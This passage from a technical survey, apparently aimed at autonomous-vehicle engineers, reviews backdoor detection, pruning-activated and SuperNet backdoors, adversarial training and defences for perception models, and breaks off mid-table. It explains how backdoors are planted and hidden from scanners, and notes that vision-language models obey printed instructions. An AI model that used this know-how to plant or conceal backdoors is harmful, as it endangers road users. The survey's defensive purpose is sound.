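All of these measures can work as intended while the vehicle runs a backdoored model, because secure boot will load any model the team has signed. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor either, so the remaining option is to examine the finished model.

The largest programme on detecting backdoors is TrojAI, which IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks the network's weights for unusual statistical patterns. It is fast but works much less well on large networks. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor, was arguably more successful.

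ODSCAN applies trigger inversion to object detectors. It first picks the pairs of classes an attacker is most likely to have linked, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit". It then places a patch near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch until the detector reports the second. Finally, it checks how often the patch works and how confident the detector is. In a test on 594 detectors, 290 of them with backdoors, ODSCAN correctly judged whether a detector had a backdoor 94% of the time.

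Ordinary adversarial patches make the last step difficult. Reese and colleagues report that patches can succeed over 50% of the time on detectors with no backdoor, while the triggers that ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors often succeed only 50 to 70% of the time. Attackers cause part of this overlap by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. TrojAI also found that false alarms on clean models sometimes rose with the amount of adversarial training. A team that uses adversarial training should therefore calibrate its scanner on clean models trained in the same way.

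ODSCAN also assumes that the trigger turns one class into another, but some backdoors affect the whole scene, making every object vanish or filling the road with false ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built DistScan for these cases in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. DistScan examines the detector's raw candidate boxes before the filter removes weak ones and duplicates, and needs neither the trigger nor the weights.

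The idea is that a clean detector's candidates roughly follow the class frequencies in its training data, and that planting a backdoor disturbs this pattern even when no trigger is present. If p is the share of each class in the training data, q its share among the candidates and m the average of the two, the score, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is

½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

Suppose the training data contain 70% cars, 20% pedestrians and 10% signs. A clean detector whose candidates split 68/21/11 scores about 0.0003. A backdoored detector whose candidates split 60/10/30 scores about 0.037, more than a hundred times as much. DistScan flags any model whose score exceeds a threshold.

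Across 288 detectors, DistScan was right 97% of the time. ODSCAN called every model clean, so it scored 50% in each test, where half the models had backdoors. This is the best published result for scene-wide backdoors, but there are several reasons to expect less in practice:

- The researchers set each scanner's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on the same models they scored it on, though they also checked a threshold chosen from clean models alone.
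- They kept only backdoors that cut the detector's mAP below 5 out of 100 when the trigger was present, so the test set contained no weak ones.
- Small settings matter. Raising the minimum confidence for counting a candidate from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy on one group of detectors from 95% to 68%.
- The images were everyday photographs, not driving scenes.

On 360 further detectors with other attacks and designs, DistScan's AUROC was 0.87 and ODSCAN's was 0.58. AUROC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DistScan relies on knowing the training data's class frequencies, which for a bought-in model may come from the same supplier that the team is checking. A supplier who knew about the test could also train the model to keep its candidates near the expected frequencies.

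When backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's positive results can be false alarms. Suppose 1% of suppliers' models contain a backdoor, and a scanner is right 94% of the time on clean and backdoored models alike. Out of 1,000 models, it catches about nine of the ten backdoors and wrongly flags about 59 clean models, so only about one flag in seven is real. A pass is more useful, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to under 0.1%, at least for the kinds the scanner can find.

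ODSCAN and DistScan look for different signs of a backdoor, so running both makes sense. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, although performance on held-out data varied. No combination can rule out every backdoor, because work cited in the survey of architectural backdoors shows that an attacker can edit weights so that no feasible computation distinguishes them from clean ones.

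Removing a backdoor is even harder. Reese and colleagues say that removing one completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, so the safer response to a confirmed backdoor is to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data.

*BadDet+* (2026) notes that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers, which software pastes into images, often fail with real objects such as traffic signs. This gives some protection, but the paper also describes how attackers can get round it by including photographs of physical triggers in the poisoned data. Developers can't rule out an attacker willing to do that work.

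### Testing the version that ships

Engineers usually compress a network so that it runs fast enough on the onboard computer. Quantisation rounds the weights, typically from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Both change the model's outputs slightly, which can push the score of a barely detected stop sign below the confidence threshold.

Quantisation can raise or lower a model's robustness, and it can also make the model look more robust than it is. Many attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the input, to decide how to change an image. Quantisation rounds the model's numbers, so the output moves in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. These attacks then stall, although the model may be no harder to fool. The team should also build attacks on the model before quantisation and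 try them on the quantised version.

*Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays hidden in the full model and appears after pruning. A common pruning method keeps the two largest of every four weights in absolute value. The attacker first trains the backdoor into the weights that will survive, then adjusts the others to cancel its effect. For example, suppose a trigger sends a signal of 1 through four weights of 0.5, 0.4, −0.39 and −0.39. The total is 0.12, too weak to activate the backdoor. Pruning removes the two negative weights and raises the total to 0.9.

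Scanning the original model would miss this backdoor, and signatures wouldn't help either, because the pruning tool works as intended. The team has to test and scan the version that will run in the vehicle.

VillainNet is a backdoor attack on SuperNets. A SuperNet is a single file containing an enormous number of smaller networks that share weights, and the vehicle switches between these subnetworks as it drives. In the paper's example, a car moving slowly through a storm uses a large, accurate subnetwork, and a car driving fast in sunshine uses a small, quick one. Oygenblik and colleagues, who presented the attack at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025, planted a backdoor that works mainly in one chosen subnetwork. They assume the attacker knows the SuperNet's design and how the vehicle selects subnetworks, and gains access through a shared pretrained model, an insider or a compromised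 training server.

Ordinary poisoning spreads to every subnetwork because they share weights. VillainNet instead trains the target subnetwork to obey the trigger while training randomly chosen others to answer correctly, with a stronger penalty for those that differ more from the target. The researchers tried three ways of measuring this difference, including the amount of computation and the share of weights in common. They then sampled 1,000 other subnetworks. The table shows some results on traffic signs, where the trigger was a coloured square.

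| Attack | Success in the target | Highest success in 1,000 others | Average number to sample before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning of all subnetworks | 99.7% on average | 99.9% | 1 |
| Smallest subnetwork, by shared weights | 83.1% | 18.3% | 77 |
| Medium subnetwork, by shared weights | 92.2% | 38.6% | 36 |
| Largest subnetwork, by shared weights | 99.4% | 11.1% | 250 |
| Largest subnetwork, by computation | 80.6% | 8.5% | 15 |

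The headline success rate of about 99% is near the top of the range, which ran from 75% to 99.9% across the main experiments, depending on the target. The figure of 66 times more computation is an average over twelve attacks, half of which needed 28 samples or fewer.

Testing 66 subnetworks is feasible, although Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers work, reported in a news item that checking on this scale is not. Testing every subnetwork would be infeasible, since there can be 10¹⁹ of them. Reese and colleagues put the scanning time for one object detector at a few hundred seconds. At five minutes each, 66 scans would take five and a half hours, and the roughly 200 needed for a 95% chance of detection would take less than a day.

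In another respect, the figure understates the difficulty. The researchers counted a subnetwork as detectable if the trigger worked on it unusually often, a test that a real defender can't run without the trigger. In the last row of the table, the trigger worked at most 8.5% of the time on any sampled subnetwork, yet the researchers counted dozens as detectable. A scanner searching for an unknown trigger would probably miss them all.

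A better approach than sampling is to choose, say, ten subnetworks before launch, scan them all, and prevent the vehicle's software from running any others. This reduces flexibility, but the team can test a list that short properly. The experiments used small images of single signs and no vehicle, so it is still unknown how well such a backdoor would work on a road.

### Do secret weights protect against deception?

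An attacker who has the weights can compute exactly how to change a patch to make it more effective. Without them, the attacker has to build the patch on another model and hope that it also works on the car's. Most such patches have failed against production cars, which suggests that keeping the weights secret is a real obstacle, but the cars' memory for signs and the low test speed make it hard to say how much the secrecy contributed.

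Attacks do carry over from one model to another if the attacker works at it. Gupta and Passerone describe road posters that make camera-based detectors see objects that aren't there. The posters worked across different detectors and scenes, and in physical tests. They also cite a single object shape, learned from final outputs alone, that misled seven models working on 3D point clouds.

Secrecy also protects less when the team started from a public pretrained network, because an attacker can download the same network and fine-tune a close copy.

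Weights also make poor secrets, because the company would have to retrain and retest the model to replace them after a theft, and it may never learn that someone has extracted a copy.

Encryption and locked ports are still worth having, since they protect the company's investment and make adversarial patches harder to build. But the team should measure robust accuracy against an attacker who already has the weights, because one successful theft would expose every vehicle running that model to such an attacker.

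## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

A team that assumes the attacker already has the weights needs a model that is harder to deceive. Adversarial training, unlike hardening, provides one by changing the network itself. During training, software alters images so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The finished network is usually the same size and speed as before, but it tends to do worse on ordinary images.

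### One training step

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(x, y; θ) is a number that grows as the model's output for an image x moves away from the correct label y. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

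Here δ is a change to the image, Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give typical settings for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With those settings, one training step goes like this:

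1. Take 128 images with their labels and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
2. For every pixel, compute whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that increases the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a pixel is now more than 0.031 from its original value, put it back at that limit.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Keep the altered images as they are and update the weights to reduce the loss on them.

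Each repetition takes a forward and backward pass through the network, so a training step needs eleven of these, compared with one in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower, though they cite newer algorithms that remove nearly all the extra time.

The search only approximates the worst change, so a model that withstands ten steps could still fail against a longer search. Zhang and colleagues checked this by attacking one of their models with 1,000 steps. Its accuracy was 56.4%, almost the same as the 56.6% against 20 steps. Five defences of other kinds in the same comparison had scored between 0% and 15% on CIFAR-10 once other researchers attacked them properly.

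### What the strength limit covers

The limit of 0.031 is about 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can barely see. Adversarial training teaches the model to withstand changes inside the set Δ, but doesn't guarantee that it will withstand changes outside it. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set depends on the application.

This small-pixel limit is a poor description of the threat to a vehicle. Someone standing by the road can't adjust every pixel of the camera's image by a few levels, but can easily put a sticker on a sign. A white sticker on red paint might raise the green value of the pixels it covers from 30 to 240, which is 26 times the permitted change, over a small part of the image. A model trained on faint changes across the whole image has not been trained on large changes confined to one area.

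To train against stickers, the team has to replace Δ with a different set, such as any colours within a region of a given size. The software then optimises the colours of a patch and pastes the patch onto objects at varying sizes, angles and brightness. The team has to choose the maximum area a patch can cover. If it trains on patches that cover a twentieth of a sign, it still has to test patches that cover a tenth.

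### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack, but that a permitted change can push across the nearby decision boundary (the line between one answer and another).

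A small example from the paper shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every ε, which is also the most an attacker can change an input. A classifier that follows every flip has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a flip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

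Their training method, TRADES, gives each of the two parts its own term in the loss. One term penalises wrong answers on the original images. The other penalises any difference between the model's outputs for an image and for its altered copy, and is multiplied by a weight, 1/λ, that the team chooses. The table shows the effect of this weight on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network; the two error columns are calculated from the accuracies.

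| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, but raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4.

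The first of these exchanges reduces the total number of errors only if attackers have altered more than about 19% of the inputs, and the last only if they have altered more than 59%. No road has that many altered inputs, so the case for adversarial training has to rest on where the errors fall. Attackers can choose the junction where they cause an error, while other errors occur by chance.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small drop to the task being easier.

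The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label, so a company with a large archive of unlabelled street footage can use that footage for this part of the training. But the term only penalizes differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered images, so a model that misses a pedestrian in both can incur no penalty from it.

### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

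Tsipras and colleagues argue that the data may make some loss of accuracy unavoidable, whatever the training method. They prove this for an artificial problem in which each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature.

In a simple example, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η in the direction of the label. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time, and an accurate model has to use it.

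An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. That average then predicts the wrong label as reliably as it used to predict the right one. The strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, barely changes.

Under the theorem, a model with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this setting. The factor of 19 is p/(1 − p), where p = 0.95 is how often the strong feature is right. A model with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

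The number 19 comes from the inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. Without an attack they disagree about 5% of the time, and the weak features are right. Under attack they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The model can't distinguish the two cases, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of all disagreements, it gets a fifth of 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, which leaves 99% clean accuracy. Under attack it gets a fifth of 95% right, which is 19%.

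More data doesn't resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict is inherent in the problem rather than caused by a small sample. The paper's experiments support this. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered images acted as extra data. As the training set grew, this gain became a loss, even when unaltered images were mixed into the training. A driving company with millions of labelled frames should expect to lose some clean accuracy.

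The same reasoning may also explain why some attacks carry over from one model to another, since models trained on similar data learn to use the same weak features.

### Separated classes and more data

The artificial problem was built to have this conflict, and road images may not have it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four real image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 0.031 can't move an image even halfway to another class. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the closest pair is 0.094 apart, excluding three bad examples out of 73,257. That is also more than twice the attacker's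 limit.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of size up to r. One such classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An altered image is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so its label doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods. The robust methods they tested, including TRADES, did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap.

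The proof is correct, but it doesn't give a team such a classifier, because the nearest-class rule requires every possible image of each class, not only the ones in the dataset. Benchmark photographs also tend to show one clear object each, whereas a pedestrian 60 m away may fill only a few pixels and look much like a post. The distances also don't account for stickers, which can change a colour value by far more than 0.212.

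The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the separation proof doesn't apply to the artificial problem, whose classes overlap. It is still an open question whether an attacker can easily change the details that give a detector its last few points of accuracy on road images. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist for some real datasets, but argue that today's models may still get their accuracy from fragile features, so robust training would still reduce it. For a team about to launch, that argument matters more than the existence proof.

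More data narrows the gap in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained models on synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generative models, showing each image only once, to measure how robustness grows with more data. In its results, robustness levels off near 90% as data and models grow, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. These models classify tiny photographs, so the results suggest that more data would make a vehicle's detector more robust, but not by how much.

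### Robust detectors in 2025 and 2026

A detector is harder to protect than a classifier because it must both identify and locate each object, and an attacker can target either task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two methods, MTD and class-wise adversarial training, that train a detector to do both under attack. A later design, RobustDet, first classifies an image as adversarial or ordinary, then uses different weights for each case. It outperforms both methods on ordinary and attacked images, but its mAP is still at least 20 points lower on attacked images.

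Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, which is close to the property that Yang and colleagues use in their proof. *LipSSD* (2026) applied such a limit to FCOS, a common detector, and tested it on KITTI driving images. Clean mAP fell from 78.7 to 74.7, a moderate loss, and performance improved by a large margin under every attack tested. However, these attacks made small changes to pixels and did not include stickers.

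To defend against attacks in the physical world, *PBCAT* (2025) includes patches in adversarial training. Training took 38 to 48 hours on three detectors, compared with 26 to 34 hours for adversarial training with small pixel changes. The more serious obstacle is that, according to the paper, adversarial training of a detector succeeds only if the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection. Nobody has published such a backbone for the YOLO family of fast detectors, so a team using YOLO would have to train its own.

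Measured robustness after adversarial training depends heavily on whether the detector is tested on the patches used in training or the attack is run again on the finished model. *IPG* (2025) did both tests. The trained detector scored very high on the training patches. When the patch attack was run again on the trained model, it succeeded about 35% less often than on the original model, which is a real gain but much smaller than the first test suggested. Clean accuracy fell somewhat.

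Adversarial training may also protect only the classes of object it covers. When Wu and colleagues compared it with their own defence, they used models trained against patches on one class at a time. A team that trains only against patches on stop signs can't assume that its model will still detect pedestrians under attack, and pedestrians were the easier target in the closed-loop simulations.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test, on detectors that merge several camera views into one overhead map of the road. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues designed a pattern that covers a whole car and makes such detectors miss it, then trained the detectors further on 500 simulated scenes containing the camouflaged car. The table gives the average precision (AP) for the car, out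 of 100.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 61.8 | 19.1 | 61.5 |
| BEVFormer-small | 72.1 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 51.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 |

The largest model regained almost all of what it had lost, while the smallest regained only about a quarter. A vehicle's computer may have to run one of the smaller models.

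The full recovery is also less impressive than it looks, because the test used the same camouflage as the training. One related model, which marks the area that vehicles occupy, scored 61.4 on the camouflaged car after training, better than its 50.9 on an ordinary car before training. Either the extra simulated scenes helped in general, or the model learned to recognise that particular pattern as a car, and neither would protect it from a new pattern. Lyu and colleagues report no score for ordinary cars after training, so the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

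### The OpenPilot and YOLOv8 experiment

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training with several other defences on two driving tasks. The first was to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded driving video, using the model from OpenPilot, a commercially available open-source driver-assistance system. The second was to find stop signs with YOLOv8, a popular object detector.

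The researchers used random noise and several designed attacks. FGSM changes every pixel once in the direction that increases the loss, and Auto-PGD does so repeatedly, adapting its step size. CAP alters the image of the car ahead frame by frame, and RP2 designs a sticker for a sign. For the distance task, they confined the changes to the area around the car ahead. They altered recorded images, not physical objects on a real road.

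Without a defence, the Auto-PGD attack made a car within 20 m appear on average 34.45 m farther away than the model estimated on the clean frame. An error that large could keep a following vehicle from braking. Random noise caused an error of only 0.30 m at that range.

Adversarial training used 9,600 altered video frames or 416 altered stop-sign images to retrain the models. Some models were trained on images from a single attack, and one model for each task was trained on an equal mix of noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and either CAP or RP2.

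Mixed training reduced the error for cars within 20 m from 34.45 m to 5.84 m under Auto-PGD and from 29.62 m to 4.89 m under CAP. But in frames with random noise, the same model's average error for cars 60 to 80 m away was −43.04 m, compared with 0.14 m for the original model. A negative error means the car appears too close, so a car 70 m ahead would seem to be about 27 m away and the vehicle might brake hard unnecessarily.

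The paper takes this as a sign that adversarial training improves short-range estimates while making long-range ones worse, but the evidence is thin. In the same range, the mixed model's error was under 1.5 m against each of the three designed attacks, well below the undefended model's. The single extreme value came under the mildest disturbance in the study and could be a real failure or a mistake in the analysis. A team that saw a similar value would have to find the cause before launch.

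Training on one attack sometimes made the detector worse against another. Under FGSM, the stop-sign detector trained on RP2 stickers scored an mAP50 (mAP at the usual 0.5 overlap threshold) of 40.78, compared with 72.65 for the undefended detector.

Mixed training avoided that collapse, but it didn't clearly improve stop-sign detection. It raised mAP50 from 70.5 to 90.6 under noise and from 72.7 to 88.6 under FGSM. But it lowered mAP50 from 95.1 to 87.9 under Auto-PGD and from 89.0 to 82.0 under RP2, the attack closest to a real sticker. Recall under RP2 rose from 83.8% to 89.0%, so whether the defence helped against that attack depends on the measure used.

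Chen and colleagues also tested four defences that clean the image before it reaches the model. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, randomisation resizes and pads the image at random, and bit-depth reduction rounds the colours to fewer levels. Diffusion repair uses an image-generating model to redraw the frame without the disturbance.

| Defence | Distance error under Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Distance error under Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Distance error under noise, 60–80 m | Stop-sign mAP50 under FGSM | Added time per frame |
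|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 0.14 m | 72.7 | none |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | −43.04 m | 88.6 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | −1.89 m | 85.5 | about 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | −24.18 m | 75.6 | about 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | −2.57 m | 74.0 | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | −5.27 m | 97.8 | 1 to 2 seconds |

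Diffusion repair gave the best results overall, but it is far too slow, because a vehicle at 35 mph travels 16 to 31 m while the software repairs one frame. The filters take about a quarter of the 83 milliseconds between frames, which might be acceptable, but blurring left most of the short-range error. Randomisation removed that error but made distant cars look more than 20 m too close.

A fifth defence, contrastive learning, trains the network to produce similar internal features for two altered copies of the same image. Chen and colleagues tested it only on stop signs. Under FGSM, mAP50 was between 75.7 and 79.7 depending on the training images, a small improvement on 72.7 but less than mixed adversarial training achieved.

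The largest weakness of the experiment is that the researchers tested the retrained models on stored images of attacks designed against the original model, whereas an attacker would design new ones. Retraining a distance model only on frames with random noise cut the Auto-PGD error within 20 m from 34.45 m to 7.43 m, and mixed adversarial training did only slightly better, at 5.84 m. Since random noise helped so much, the stored attacks were probably tuned closely to the old weights, and most retraining might have made them less effective. The fall to 5.84 m is therefore an optimistic estimate of the protection that mixed training provides.

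Auto-PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM, because it takes many steps instead of one. But on stop signs it left the undefended detector with an mAP50 of 95.1, while plain noise cut the score to 70.5. Either its settings didn't suit the task or its perturbation limit was tighter, so the high scores against it are weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

The adversarial-training results also have no row for clean images, so they don't measure the loss of accuracy on them, which is the main argument against the method. The contrastive-learning results do include that row, with an mAP50 of about 99.4, so this would have been easy to measure. A team that repeats this experiment on its own model should also test on clean images, with results broken down by distance, and redesign the attacks after each retraining.

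### Vision-language models without adversarial training

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, propose avoiding adversarial training altogether. They fine-tuned six vision-language models on three driving tasks: naming a traffic sign, choosing whether to steer left, right or straight on, and finding a car in the image. They then tested the models on attacks not used in training: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road, and RAUCA, a camouflage for cars.

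Shadows reduced the accuracy of a conventional sign classifier, YOLOv5-cls, from 94.9% to 55.8%, and that of ViT-small, a small vision transformer, from 96.2% to 23.1%. The vision-language models kept between 79.6% and 86.5% on the same task. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 69% for YOLOv5-cls and 60% for ViT-small, but cut their clean accuracy to 74% and 68%. The vision-language models did not need this training, which changed their scores by no more than 3 points.

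The paper's summary gives the average loss under attack as less than 8%, but its detailed results are slightly worse. When the researchers tuned a separate model for each task, the average loss was about 8.7 points over all tasks and 12.7 points on traffic signs, which is still far better than the conventional networks did.

The attacks, however, were black-box attacks that, according to the paper, earlier researchers had developed against conventional networks. An attack's failure on a model it wasn't designed for doesn't show that the model is robust. Lyu and colleagues also tested RAUCA, which lowered the AP of five multi-camera detectors by only 3.5 to 6.1 points, about the same as the 5 to 7 points of accuracy that most of the vision-language models lost to it. The measures differ, but judged by RAUCA alone, the multi-camera detectors would also have seemed inherently robust. Yet the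 camouflage designed for them lowered BEVFormer-base's AP from 61.8 to 19.1.

Vision-language models usually rely on an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into numbers for the language model, and many use the same few public encoders. This gives an attacker a good place to start on these models too. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that weaknesses in encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP carry over to every model that uses them, and they list a published attack on CLIP's encoder. All the models whose encoders MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe use CLIP, an open copy of it or SigLIP, so an attacker could download the encoder and design a pattern against it. The CHAI experiments showed that vision-language models can also follow printed instructions, a weakness that a conventional sign classifier doesn't have.

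Speed remains an obstacle. One of the models, LLaVA-7B, took 851 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The faster NVILA took 80 milliseconds on the same kind of hardware, which would use up nearly all the time between camera frames even on a chip much more powerful than most vehicles carry. Rounding LLaVA-7B's weights, which was meant to speed it up, slowed it to about 2.2 seconds with 8-bit weights and 11.7 seconds with 4-bit ones.

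MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest running a vision-language model alongside the existing perception model and sending both outputs to the planner. That would keep the existing model's clean accuracy and add a second model with different weaknesses. The proposal doesn't include a rule for what the vehicle should do when the two disagree.

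## Checks in the running vehicle, and whether layers add up

A run-time check tests sensor data or detections while the vehicle drives. One example is a vision-language model that runs beside the existing perception model. Every check uses computing time. Each one also sometimes raises an alarm on an ordinary road, so the vehicle needs a rule for how to respond.

### Attack detectors

An attack detector looks for signs of tampering in the sensor data. Several published detectors search the image for the patch itself. LGS smooths any area where the colours change unusually sharply. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that differ statistically from ordinary photographs.

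NutNet gave the best overall protection in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, but it took about 71 milliseconds per image, leaving 12 of the 83 milliseconds between frames for everything else. PAD protected pedestrian detection almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image. NutNet's AP averaged 76.5 but was as low as 55.8 in its worst result.

The same researchers photographed 30 kinds of patch in the real world from up to 9 m away. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. A vehicle approaches a pedestrian in its path roughly head-on. Even at 25 mph it needs about 10 m to stop, so these photographs don't cover the distances at which a defence could prevent a crash.

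Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, look for inconsistency instead of a patch. Their detector works in five steps:

1. It takes the left, centre and right camera images from the current moment and from one time step earlier. The three views overlap.
2. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers.
3. An attention layer compares the three cameras with each other.
4. Another attention layer compares the two moments.
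5. A final layer labels the current images as ordinary or as one of three attacks.

The three attacks are Poltergeist, ESIA and SNAL. Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the picture. SNAL makes faint pixel changes so that a detector reports objects that aren't there. AD² labelled all 4,450 simulated test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics processor.

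Perfect accuracy on a test this size is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because only 1,780 of the samples were clean. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 0.17% of frames, or about 60 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. CyberDet, an older detector in the same comparison, mislabelled 2.5% of clean frames despite an overall accuracy of 98.1%. At the same frame rate, that would be 900 false alarms an hour.

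Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that an attacker who did know would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes difficult. That is plausible for Poltergeist and ESIA but less so for SNAL, which alters the pixels directly. They also trained and tested AD² on the same three attacks. These did not include a sticker on a stop sign, which would probably be harder to catch because it looks the same to every camera and in every frame.

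Their driving tests do show that brief attacks can work. Blurring one frame in eleven, about twice a second, cut the driving score of the agent Transfuser from 100 to 36. But the scores are noisy. Another agent, Interfuser, scored 74 with no attack and 100 under several attacks, so small differences between runs mean little.

### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result for a given image. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, does this for image classifiers by hiding parts of the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs. Their attacker can place one square patch of 20 × 20 pixels anywhere on an image of 128 × 128, which is 2.4% of its area. The defence works like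 this:

1. Make 36 copies of the image and black out a different square of 38 × 38 pixels in each. The squares overlap enough that any permitted patch lies wholly inside at least one of them.
2. Classify all 36 copies. If the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, note the most common answer and take each copy that disagrees with it. Black out a second square in that copy, trying all 36 positions. If the copy's answer never changes, return it.
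4. If no disagreeing answer survives step 3, return the most common one.

To see why this works, suppose the classifier labels the unpatched sign correctly under every single square and every pair of squares, which makes 666 combinations. When the attacker adds a patch, some square S covers it completely. With S in place the patch has no effect, so the classifier is right whichever second square is added.

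If all 36 answers agree, they are right, because the copy covered by S gives the right answer. A wrong answer can't pass step 3, because S is one of the second squares and restores the right answer. If the most common answer is wrong, the copy covered by S still gives the right answer under every second square, so step 3 returns it.

If all 666 answers for a clean image are correct, the defence is therefore guaranteed to return the correct label when any one patch of the stated size is added to that image, whatever the patch's position or content, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The guarantee doesn't cover two patches or a larger one. The vehicle can't check the condition on the road because it has neither a clean image nor the correct label, so certified accuracy is a test-set result and can't serve as a live safety signal.

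The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 2,000 test signs.

| | Ordinary training, no defence | Ordinary training, with masking defence | Mask-aware training, with masking defence |
|---|---|---|---|
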